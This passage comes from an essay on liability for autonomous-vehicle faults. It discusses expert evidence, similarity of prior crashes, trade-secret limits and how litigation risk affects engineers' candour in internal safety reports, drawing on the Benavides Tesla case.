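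An expert's explanation also has to satisfy the judge. In American federal courts, the expert must be qualified, use a reliable method and help the jury with the facts. A heat map that might not show what caused the controller's decision would be easy to challenge. An experiment that changed one thing and measured the effect would be stronger evidence, but the other side could still object that the simulation did not match the crash. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* likewise argued that the conditions in Tesla's track tests were not similar enough to those of the crash.

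The similarity requirement also affects evidence of earlier crashes. Plaintiffs want to show a pattern, but crashes that look alike can have different causes, as with Waymo and the school buses. An engineer's evidence that ten crashes came from the same fault helps a lawyer much more than ten reports of cars hitting parked vehicles.

### Trade secrets and candour

The company may object that the evidence would expose its software to competitors. Courts can allow only lawyers and independent experts to see the evidence, or keep documents sealed. These limits protect the company while still letting the injured person use the evidence, but they also prevent engineers at other companies from learning about a fault they may have built into their own cars. A confidential settlement also keeps that information from them.

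A harder conflict arises inside the company. The engineer's write-up of the March simulation helped colleagues understand the fault, but it also proved that the company knew about it. A cautious lawyer might advise engineers to write less or to discuss faults only by phone. That would leave the next engineer and any accident investigator with less to work from.

In *Benavides*, Tesla admitted in discovery that it knew of eight other crashes in which inattentive drivers had been using automatic steering. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to use these crashes as evidence, although they had not shown that the crashes were similar enough to the one in the case. She told the jury not to infer that a defect had caused the other crashes. Tesla says the plaintiffs nevertheless used earlier accidents to argue that it had put expansion ahead of safety.

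American law already protects some kinds of candour. Plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, so a company can fix a fault without weakening its defence. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Neither rule would protect the report on the March simulation, which the company wrote before the crash.

Protecting every internal safety report would encourage engineers to be frank, but it would deprive the injured person of some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect opinions that engineers give to safety investigators while leaving logs, test results and earlier warnings available to the court. Engineers would still have some reason to be careful about what they wrote, but the company could not hide a known fault by including it in a safety review.

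How much a company risks by being candid depends on the form of liability. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defect whether or not it knew about it, so a company gains little by not running the March simulation. Florida's rules for compensating victims of defective products are similar, but punitive damages there require intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and what a company knew is central to proving either. In *Benavides*, the punitive award was nearly five times the compensation. A company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to worry about what its engineers write down, but a company that avoids looking for faults will leave more of them on the road.
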